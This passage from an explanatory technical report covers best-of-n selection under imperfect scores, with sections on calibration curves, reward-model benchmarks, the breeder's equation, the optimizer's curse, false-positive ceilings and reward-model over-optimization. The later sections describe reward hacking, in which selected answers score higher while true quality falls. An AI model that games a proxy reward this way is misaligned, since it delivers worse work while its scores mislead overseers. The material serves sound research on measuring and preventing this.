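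Failures among the top-scoring answers seem uncommon, however, and ordinary measures often predict them. Gui and colleagues also examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top four answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on one set of programming problems. They also split each combination's data in half and found nine cases, among 130 half-samples, where choosing a smaller n on one half improved results on the other. The quality of the top four answers predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for rank accuracy, a difference within the margin of error. Checking the top answers is still worthwhile because it shows directly whether they are better than a random pick.

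### Building a calibration curve

A *calibration curve* plots average true value against a candidate's rank by score. To build one for a best-of-n search:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts and score a large pool of answers to each, for example 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. Scoring is cheap, so the pool can be much larger than the number of labels.
2. Rank the answers within each prompt and convert the ranks to percentiles. Tied answers share the average of their ranks.
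3. Divide the percentiles into bands that get narrower toward the top, such as 0–50, 50–90, 90–99 and 99–100.
4. Pick answers at random within each band, spread them over as many prompts as possible, and run the trusted evaluation on them. Human labelers should not see the scores.
5. Average the true values in each band and plot them. The standard error of each average is the standard deviation of its labels divided by the square root of their number.

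If the curve rises all the way, higher scores indicate better candidates across the whole range. If it flattens near the top, the highest scorers are no better than those just below them, and if it turns down, they are worse. The curve also determines what best-of-n returns at each n, as a later section shows.

Getting enough labels for the top-scoring answers is difficult. If the searcher spreads 200 labels evenly, only about two fall in the top 1%. The table compares this with giving half the labels to the top 1%. It assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and that about half the answers in each band are right.

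| | Even sampling | Half the labels in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the top 1% | 2 | 100 |
| Standard error, top 1% | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Labels in the other 99% | 198 | 100 |
| Standard error, other 99% | 0.036 | 0.05 |
| Standard error, overall average | 0.035 | 0.05 |

With two labels from the top 1%, the estimated share of right answers there can only be 0, a half or 1. Weighted sampling cuts the standard error of that estimate to a seventh and raises the standard error of the overall average by only about 40%. To calculate the overall average from a weighted sample, the searcher must weight each band's average by the band's share of candidates. If 70% of answers are right in the top band and 40% elsewhere, the plain average of the 200 labels is 55%, but the true figure is 40.3%.

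When n is already fixed, running the search on 200 prompts and labeling the winners is simpler. For a right-or-wrong target, this gives a standard error of at most 0.035. But these labels give little information about other values of n, or about whether the score fails only near the top.

Sometimes labels already exist for randomly drawn answers. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such label per prompt to estimate the true value of best-of-n. The method scores extra unlabeled answers to find where the labeled one ranks, then weights its label by how likely best-of-n is to return that answer relative to a random draw. It also uses an easily obtained prediction of each answer's true value and corrects the prediction with the weighted labels.

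In a simulation where Schweisthal and colleagues knew the true values, the 95% interval widened from 0.052 at n = 8 to 0.455 at n = 256, because fewer of the labeled answers were ones the search might pick. By the same weighting, 200 random labels are about as informative as 47 labeled answers that the search picked at n = 8, six at n = 64 and fewer than two at n = 256. Using the predictions without correction gave an interval only 0.004 wide at n = 256, but the estimate was off by 0.369.

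### Which measurements predict later results

Researchers have tested whether offline measurements of a reward model predict the results of using it to select answers or to train a language model. This training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt to measure how well a reward model's score tracks its target, using a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used each reward model's scores to build pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190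 votes on the trained models' answers. Pairwise accuracy on a separate set of human votes best predicted the final ratings, and the benchmark's correlation with those ratings reached 0.77.

Measures of how well each reward model ranked 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the final ratings. A reward model can rank the language models correctly while scoring many individual answers wrongly, because the errors average out. One reward model ordered only 67% of answer pairs correctly, but its ranking of the 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking.

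The figure of 0.77 is weak evidence by itself. It comes from nine reward models, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also tried many measures, which makes it more likely that one would score high by chance. They trained on fixed pairs, so their results may not apply to methods where the model keeps generating new answers.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested selection and training separately. Their benchmark asks a reward model to find the one correct answer among four (except in one category, where several are correct). They evaluated 113 reward models on it, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. Benchmark scores and best-of-16 results correlated at 0.87. The answers came from a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones produced answers too similar in quality for the choice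 of reward model to matter much.

For training, they used 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method in which the language model generates answers and learns from their scores. The starting model was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the final tests. Four of the runs show the pattern (best-of-16 and PPO results come from different sets of tests, so they are comparable only within a column):

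| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, weaker | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best of the 17 at selection, but training with it barely improved on the starting model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being built on a different model from the one being trained. Among the nine good reward models from the same lineage with matching training prompts, benchmark scores varied by 19 points but PPO results by only 1.2. The benchmark was useful for ruling out very bad reward models for training, but not for ranking the decent ones.

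*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Training also depends on the gaps between scores, since it strengthens each answer according to how far its score exceeds the average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write, training is slow, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores.

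They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true target. One of the reward models they trained with was the target with its scores squeezed closer together, which kept the order perfect but cut the variance to 0.111. It improved the language model much more slowly than reward models that ordered only about two thirds of the model's own answers correctly but had variances around 0.6. After one pass through the training data, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers, and highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to train the language model poorly, so the negative figure shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because inaccurate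 reward models eventually stop improving the language model on the true target and may undo earlier gains.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, tried to develop a better test from this work. They argue that a misordered pair does little harm if the worse answer still scores below the language model's current average, since training won't make that answer more likely. They stopped counting such errors and compared the adjusted accuracy with ordinary accuracy across 13 reward models and four language models. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

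For selection, a score's accuracy on the searcher's own candidates is a useful guide, especially if the searcher also checks the top-scoring ones. No offline measure is yet good enough to choose among decent reward models for training, so a searcher would do better to run a short training trial with each and use the trusted evaluations on the trained models' answers.

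## Predicting what one round of selection gains

A searcher can use the correlation between score and target, the selection intensity, and the standard deviation of the candidates' true values to predict how much true value one round of selection will add.

### The gain formula

Suppose that scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution. Candidates with the same score s then have an average true value of

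mean of v + β × (s − mean of s), where β = Cov(v, s) / Var(s).

Cov(v, s) is the covariance of true value and score, and Var(s) is the variance of the scores. If the promoted candidates score D points above the mean on average, their true values average βD above the mean. Selection intensity, i, is D divided by the standard deviation of the scores, SD(s). Replacing D with i × SD(s) gives

gain = i × Cov(v, s) / SD(s).

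The correlation r equals Cov(v, s) / (SD(v) × SD(s)), so the formula becomes

gain = i × r × SD(v).

In a best-of-n search, i is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of true value.

| Candidates | Selection intensity | Gain, correlation 0.5 | Gain, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
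| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

For example, if the running times of 100 programs have a standard deviation of 5 seconds and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true speed, the top-scoring program should be about 6.3 seconds faster than average. With a perfect score, it would be 12.5 seconds faster.

Intensity grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a better evaluator can replace a lot of extra search. With a correlation of 0.6, a search gains 1.50 from 100 candidates. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs an intensity of 3.01 to gain as much, which takes about 460 candidates. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 at 100 candidates is therefore equivalent to searching between four and five times as many. At 10,000 candidates, it is equivalent to searching about thirty times as many.

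Animal breeders have long used this calculation. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter of Walsh and Lynch's textbook on quantitative genetics, traces elements of it to Pearson in 1903 and credits Lush with popularizing it in 1937. Breeders usually write it as the breeder's equation, R = h²S. S is how far the selected parents' average trait exceeds the population's, R is the expected improvement in their offspring, and h² is the heritability, the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. The score is an animal's own measured trait, and the target is its breeding value, which is what it passes on. Heritability is then the slope β, and its square root is the correlation between score and target, which breeders call the *accuracy* of selection.

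In one of the chapter's examples, a trait has a mean of 30 and a heritability of 0.3, and the breeder picks five parents that average 37. The offspring should average 30 + 0.3 × 7 = 32.1. But the best parents have the fewest offspring. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring lowers the parents' average to 34.7 and the expected gain from 2.1 to 1.4. The same correction applies to program evolution if the system edits some promoted programs more often than others.

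The score doesn't have to come from the candidate. Bulls give no milk, but a breeder can choose them by their sisters' yields. A full sister's yield is half as accurate a guide as an animal's own record would be, so at the same selection intensity the gain is half as large.

The formula depends on the average true value rising in a straight line with the score. If the line bends, two groups with the same average score can have different average true values. The next section covers errors that are not normally distributed, which can cause such a bend.

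### When selection lowers the target

The covariance form shows when selecting higher scores makes the target worse. If the score is v + b + e, with systematic mismatch b and independent noise e, then

Cov(v, s) = Var(v) + Cov(v, b).

Noise does not appear in this expression, so it can't turn a gain into a loss, but it shrinks the gain by increasing SD(s). The target falls only if Cov(v, b) is below −Var(v), meaning that candidates one point better on the target tend to lose more than one point through mismatch.

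*Constructing Goodhart* makes a similar point about noise and then examines where a harmful proxy comes from. Its example is the old story of a Soviet nail factory that managers judged by the number of nails it made. A faster machine makes more nails of the same size, so the count is a good score for choosing machines, but it is a poor one for choosing molds, because a smaller mold yields more nails by making each one smaller.

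For example, suppose the target is N + Z and the score is N alone, where N is a standardized count and Z is a standardized measure of size. If count and size vary independently and equally, the covariance between score and target is Var(N) and their correlation is 0.71, so selection works well. If each extra unit of count reduces size by 1.5 units, the covariance is Var(N) − 1.5 × Var(N), or −0.5 × Var(N), and each increase in the count lowers the target.

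*Constructing Goodhart* suggests that real systems usually start close to such trade-offs, because people have already made the improvements that require no sacrifice. Even then, pushing for one quality may help at first. A factory that makes too few, needlessly perfect nails would benefit from a push for quantity until it passed the best balance between the two. A search may go through the same change. Early programs differ mostly in whether they work at all, which affects every quality together, while later ones may differ mostly in which qualities they sacrifice. A correlation measured on the early programs would then poorly predict the gain from selecting among the later ones.

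### Raising the correlation with the same evaluator

Averaging repeated evaluations raises the correlation, but with a fixed number of evaluations it means scoring fewer candidates. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* considers a breeder who can make 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. If the breeder measures 500 animals once each, the parents are the top 10%, a selection intensity of 1.75, but if the breeder measures 100 animals five times each, they are the top half, an intensity of 0.79.

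Averaging five evaluations at a reliability of 0.2 multiplies the correlation by 1.67, according to the formula in the last section. That does not make up for the lost intensity, so the gain is about a quarter smaller. Even at a reliability close to zero, five evaluations would only about break even.

The answer changes if the search needs only one winner. Selecting the best of 500 has an intensity of 3.04, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100, a much smaller difference. Scoring 100 candidates five times each then gives a larger gain than scoring 500 once whenever the reliability is below about 0.6. Repeated scoring compares even better when proposing a candidate uses as much of the budget as scoring it.

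Comparing candidates under the same conditions can raise the correlation without extra evaluations. In 1961, Gardner divided a maize field into blocks and selected the best plants within each, which improved yield by about 4% a year. Selecting across the whole field had mostly rewarded plants on good soil. If differences between blocks account for half the variance in the scores, removing them multiplies the gain by about 1.4. Drawing new test cases for each program creates the same problem as selecting across the whole field, and scoring competing programs on the same cases removes it.

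### Why the winner's score overstates its value

The top candidate's true value is on average lower than its score, even when the evaluator is unbiased for every candidate. A candidate is more likely to win when its error is positive, so the winners' errors do not average out to zero. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Take three options with evenly spaced true values, and estimate each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. These are the average results of choosing the highest estimate:

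| Gap between neighboring true values | Winner's estimate minus its true value | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The figures in the middle column come from a correction Smith and Winkler (2007) made to their paper. A simulation error had made the original figures too small, for example 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a gap of 1. The overstatement also grows with the number of options. With thirty equally good options, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

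The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is in the optimistic estimate, not in the decision. The optimism does harm when somebody relies on the winning score, for example to decide whether the winner is good enough to deploy or whether one search method beats another.

The correction, *shrinkage*, moves each score toward the mean. It uses the same line as the gain formula, so the corrected estimate is

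mean of v + β × (s − mean of s).

Suppose true values have a variance of 1 and the score adds noise with a variance of 3. The scores then have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, their correlation with the true values is 0.5, and β is 1/4. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 5.0 points above the mean. Multiplying by β gives a gain of 1.25, matching the first table.

Shrinkage needs the mean and spread of the true values and the size of the errors. Smith and Winkler treat the mean and spread as a prior distribution, which describes how good candidates are likely to be before anyone scores them. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* ask where such a prior should come from. This is a serious problem for a single decision among a few unfamiliar options, but a search with many candidates can estimate much of the prior from its own scores, using repeated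 evaluations to separate out the noise. Gelman recalls that his 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu tried two corrections. Hierarchical Bayes estimates the spread of the true values from all the results together, and the parametric bootstrap simulates the selection to see how much it inflates the winner.

Overestimating the spread of true values leaves part of the bias in place. If the searcher in the example thought true values had a variance of 3, β would be 1/2 and the corrected estimate would be 2.5, still twice the winner's actual advantage.

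Systematic mismatch causes a similar error, because the repeating part of the score is v + b, not v. In the last section's example, the reliability was 0.5, but the repeating part of the score had a correlation of only 0.6 with the target. Shrinking by the reliability would multiply each score's distance from the mean by 0.5. If the mismatch is unrelated to true value, the right multiplier is 0.18, so the estimate of the winner's advantage would be nearly three times the correct value. Rescoring the winner removes only the overstatement caused by noise, so the right slope must be estimated from trusted evaluations.

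Shrinking every candidate's score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, but the order can change when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels add the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts all the labels equally will take that box and get 45 coins instead of 50.

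In *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024) calculated how much gain a plant breeder loses this way. They considered two groups of equal size and genetic quality, one scored with an accuracy of 0.6 and the other with 0.9. If the breeder promotes the top 10% by raw score, 72% of the chosen plants come from the group with the less accurate scores, because noise spreads its scores more widely. The average gain is 1.19 standard deviations, compared with 1.36 for the best possible selection, which takes only 28% of its plants from that group. If the breeder promotes only the top 1% by raw score, 95% come from the less accurately scored group, and the best possible selection would gain 42% more.

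Melchinger and colleagues prove that shrinking each group's scores by its own factor, then applying one cutoff to all groups, gives the best possible result. The same problem arises in program evolution when the database ranks programs that have run once alongside programs whose scores average many runs. Programs that got lucky in their only run will take too many of the top places unless the system shrinks single-run scores more than averaged ones.

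### The ceiling set by false positives

A pass-or-fail check gives no ranking among the candidates it accepts, so its gain depends on how many of them are right. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the share of right candidates that pass, and f the share of wrong candidates that pass. The share of accepted candidates that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose every right candidate passes, along with 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of candidates are right, then of every 1,000 candidates, 100 right ones and about 45 wrong ones pass, so about 69% of those that pass are right. If only 1% are right, 10 right ones and about 50 wrong ones pass, and the share falls to about 17%.

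Drawing new candidates until one passes does not improve these figures. Each draw is independent, so the first candidate to pass is a random member of the group that passes, however many failed before it. More attempts only make it more likely that the search returns something. With 1% of candidates right, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
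|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 0% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 9 points of right answers and 45 points of wrong ones. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting answers is worthwhile on average only when more than c / (1 + c) of the accepted answers are right. That threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 80% when c is 4. Lowering f raises the ceiling. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof has an f of zero, so everything it accepts is right and more attempts can only help.

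Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling in code generation, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. They used two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a basic set of tests and a much larger extended set. They used the basic tests as the check and the extended tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. For HumanEval, each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem.

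Weaker models' programs more often passed the basic tests but failed the extended ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match the single-attempt accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, because the share of their accepted programs that were correct was below that accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct answer a value of 1 and subtracted various penalties for wrong ones. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if attempts cost nothing.

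They also found that the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because the ceiling for each problem stays the same while more of the accepted answers are for hard problems. Suppose half the problems have a 50% success rate per attempt and half have 1%, with the same check as before. After one attempt, 87% of accepted answers are right, since nearly all of them are for easy problems. After a hundred attempts, the search has also returned an answer to almost every hard problem, and only 56% of accepted answers are right.

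As a comparison of models, these results are now mainly of historical interest, since they cover older ones such as Llama 3.1 and Code Llama. They also come from short coding problems with tests written by people. The share of wrong answers rose much more slowly with extra attempts for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers could not explain why. The arithmetic of the ceiling does not depend on the model, though, and later work is consistent with it. In Hou's 2026 experiment on grade-school math, described earlier, 20.9% of answers were right and a checker gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time. From those averages, the formula predicts that about 70% of accepted answers will be right. The search got only 53.1% of questions right, because the right answers were concentrated on the easier questions. A searcher should therefore apply the formula separately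 to each level of difficulty.

### More candidates or a better test: the case of drug discovery

Drug companies have greatly increased the number of compounds they can make and test. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make each year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. They propose that the tests used to choose compounds became worse at predicting which ones would help patients, and that even a small decline could cancel out a huge increase in screening.

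In Scannell and Bosley's model, a compound's test result and its true value, meaning its eventual success in people, follow a joint normal distribution. *Predictive validity* is the correlation between the two. A compound is good if its true value exceeds a high threshold, so good compounds are rare. The company promotes compounds whose test results exceed a second threshold, which it can make stricter if it screens more compounds for each one it promotes. Scannell and Bosley judge the process by the share of promoted compounds that are good, whereas the gain formula measures their average quality.

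The following figures apply the model to a case where 1% of compounds are good.

| Screening process | Good compounds among those promoted, starting validity 0.3 | Good compounds among those promoted, starting validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the top 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 23% |
| Promote the top 1 in 10,000 | 12% | 35% |
| Promote the top 1 in 1,000, with validity 0.1 higher | 14% | 35% |

Raising a test's validity by 0.1 gains more than doing ten times as much screening when validity starts low, and roughly the same when it starts at 0.5. Scannell and Bosley find that over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in validity matters more than a tenfold change in the amount of screening. When validity is very low, even several orders of magnitude more screening barely helps.

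Several mediocre tests in a row may also be a poor substitute for a good one. Scannell and Bosley compared such series in a case where a tenth of compounds are good and each test passes the top tenth. One test with a validity of 0.9 needed 14 compounds for each good one found. Two tests at 0.7 needed 33, and three at 0.6 needed 70. The single test also promoted a higher share of good compounds. (The section on promotion rules returns to tests in stages.)

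The arithmetic is sound under these assumptions, but the historical explanation is less certain. Scannell and Bosley suggest that laboratory models of disease that predict well soon lead to effective treatments, so researchers stop needing them and move on to diseases whose models predict badly. This is a hypothesis, and they have no measurements of validity over the decades to test it. Nobody can measure validity precisely, because companies can't try large numbers of compounds in people. When the paper's reviewers asked whether validity could be estimated in advance for a new disease, Scannell and Bosley answered that estimates would be educated guesses at best.

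The comparison also leaves out how hard each improvement is to make. Doing ten times as much screening may be easy, while nobody may know how to raise a test's validity by 0.1. The results depend partly on assuming a normal distribution. When Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes different.

People who search for programs or answers are better placed, because they can run trusted evaluations on a sample of their own candidates, but an improvement of 0.1 in the correlation is still hard to detect. With 200 labeled candidates and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60. Testing both evaluators on the same candidates usually makes the comparison more precise, because the two measured correlations then share much of their sampling error.

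## Choosing how many candidates to select from

In some best-of-n searches, the winner's true value falls past a certain n even though its score keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimization*, or reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model. The gain formula rules it out because it assumes normal distributions, under which any positive correlation between score and target means that the search keeps improving as n grows and selection intensity rises. Predicting over-optimization therefore requires a closer look at the highest-scoring candidates.

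### Early measurements of over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments on so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true values. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then used each proxy to pick the best of n answers and looked up that answer's gold score.

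They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers' distribution has moved from that of the model's ordinary answers. OpenAI explains the measure with a simple case. If a search keeps only answers from a set that the model hits with probability p, the divergence is −log p, so keeping the top 1/n gives log n. Best-of-n is slightly less strict, and its divergence is

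log n − (n − 1)/n,

provided that scores do not tie. This is 0.6 at n = 4, 3.2 at n = 64, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms).

With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence. For example, if a proxy gave its best results at n = 16, the winners would be no better than random answers by about n = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a test that went up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance.

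The αd part of the curve agrees with the gain formula, since selection intensity is roughly √2 × d when n is large. The formula doesn't predict the falling part because, as the last section showed, independent normal noise can't turn a gain into a loss. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that something else must have caused the fall.

Training a language model on the proxies by reinforcement learning also over-optimized them. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the divergence at which one method peaks does not predict where the other will. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding of over-optimization to methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

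Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the search may use a divergence of K, the gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. In their model, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. However hard it optimizes, the search can at best pick the best of those 2M answers, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows as √(2 log 2M).

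The divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, so n should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Extra data also raises the limit on the gain very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(log M) by only 12%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments again used a large reward model as the truth. The theory explains why gains level off but does not explain why they reverse.

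### How the calibration curve sets the result at each n

A calibration curve, built from trusted evaluations as described earlier, gives the average true value Q(u) of candidates at score percentile u. The percentile of the highest of n scores has density nu^(n−1), which piles up near 1 as n grows. The average true value of the winner is therefore

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × nu^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

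Gui and colleagues base their analysis of best-of-n on this identity. It lets a searcher use one labeled pool to calculate V(n) for every n up to the pool's size, by averaging the winner's true value over all subsets of n candidates.

The four answers from the first section show how the number of candidates affects the result. Their true values, listed from the lowest faulty score to the highest, were 0.90, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70. An answer picked at random has an average true value of 0.743. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers lowers the average to 0.693. The average is 0.698 when picking the highest-scoring of three, and the highest-scoring of all four has a true value of 0.700. The result drops at first because the lowest-scoring answer has the highest true value, then recovers slightly because the scores rank the other three correctly.

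An extra candidate matters only if it outscores the current winner. The current winner lies below percentile u with probability u^n, and the newcomer lies above it with probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q that the newcomer jumps across gives

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight u^n(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of going from 99 candidates to 100 depends mostly on whether the calibration curve is rising or falling around the 99th percentile. V(n) can fall only if the calibration curve falls somewhere, because otherwise no term in the integral is negative. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that V(n) has no more turning points than Q does. If Q has a single peak, a searcher can stop at the first n where adding another candidate doesn't improve V(n).

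Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had already used the same representation. They state that V(n) can have at most one turning point, whatever the true values are. That is too strong, because it fails when the calibration curve turns twice. Suppose answers in the bottom half by score are right 20% of the time, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles 60%, those between the 90th and 99.9th 20%, and the top 0.1% always. The results are:

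| n | Winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 24% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 71% |

A searcher who stopped at the first decline would settle on n = 3 and miss the much better result at n = 1,000. Such a curve is probably unusual, but averaging over easy and hard questions can produce a curve that changes direction several times, even if the curve for each question does so only once.

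### Is an extreme score due to quality or error?

Whether the calibration curve turns down at the top depends on what best explains an extreme score. Suppose half the answers are right (true value 1) and half are wrong (true value 0), and each score is the true value plus an independent error. An answer that scores 8 is then either right, with an error of 7, or wrong, with an error of 8. The odds that it is right depend on how much rarer an error of 8 is than an error of 7.

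The table gives the chance that the answer is right for three kinds of error, all with a standard deviation of 1. Laplace errors fall off exponentially on both sides of zero. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are much more common.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
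| 4 | 97% | 80% | 74% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 80% | 63% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 80% | 55% |

With normal errors, an error of 8 is about 1,800 times rarer than an error of 7, so a very high score is strong evidence of a right answer. With Laplace errors, an error one point larger is always about four times rarer, so the evidence stops getting stronger at high scores. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 8 is only 1.7 times rarer than an error of 7, and larger errors one point apart are almost equally common. Right and wrong answers are then about equally likely to get a very high score, so the chance of a right answer returns to the original 50%.

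Gui and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any bounded true value with independent added error. As n grows, selection with normal errors approaches the best possible value, selection with Laplace errors levels off above the average, and selection with heavy-tailed errors eventually returns to the average. In the heavy-tailed case, if some moderate n beats a random pick, there must be a best n. For right-or-wrong answers, half of them right, they calculated a best n of 5, 11 and about 23 when errors follow t distributions with one, three and five degrees of freedom. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these values. A larger n never hurts if the logarithm of the error's density bends downward everywhere, a property called log-concavity. Without this property, the calibration curve falls for some mix of good and bad candidates.

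Whether the errors are independent of correctness matters as much as the shape of their tail. Suppose the errors are still normal, but with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong answers. The score still orders 67% of pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly. Two thirds of the answers that score 2 are right, but only 14% of those that score 4 and fewer than one in a thousand of those that score 6. Extreme scores come almost entirely from the group with the larger errors, here the wrong answers, so with a large enough n, best-of-n would do far worse than picking at random. If the right answers had the larger errors, an extreme score would be excellent evidence that an answer is right.

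Gui and colleagues tested the theory on 162 synthetic combinations of error type, correlation and distribution of true values, with n up to 512. In the main set of 54, where true values were spread evenly over a range, 24 combinations showed a clear decline, 20 kept rising to n = 512, and 10 leveled off or were inconclusive. Errors from the four heaviest-tailed t distributions produced a decline at every correlation tested. Errors from a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom never did. In theory they must eventually, but the distribution's tail is so close to normal that the decline lies far beyond n = 512.

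A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value.

In twelve further combinations, the errors were normally distributed but their size depended on the candidate's true value. When good candidates had the larger errors, selection kept improving up to n = 512 in all six combinations. When poor candidates had the larger errors, selection got worse as n grew in four of six, and in the worst case the selected candidates ended up worse than a random pick. The score in one of those four combinations still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

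### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart effects

Several papers classify these outcomes under Goodhart's law, but they use the same terms differently. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the effect weak if the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring candidates falls to zero as selection becomes stricter, and strong if it becomes negative. With normal distributions, the correlation approaches zero but the candidates' average goal value keeps rising, so "weak" includes a case where stricter selection still helps.

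In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call that case "benign" and reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum.

| Case | Average goal under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, normal error | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
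| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
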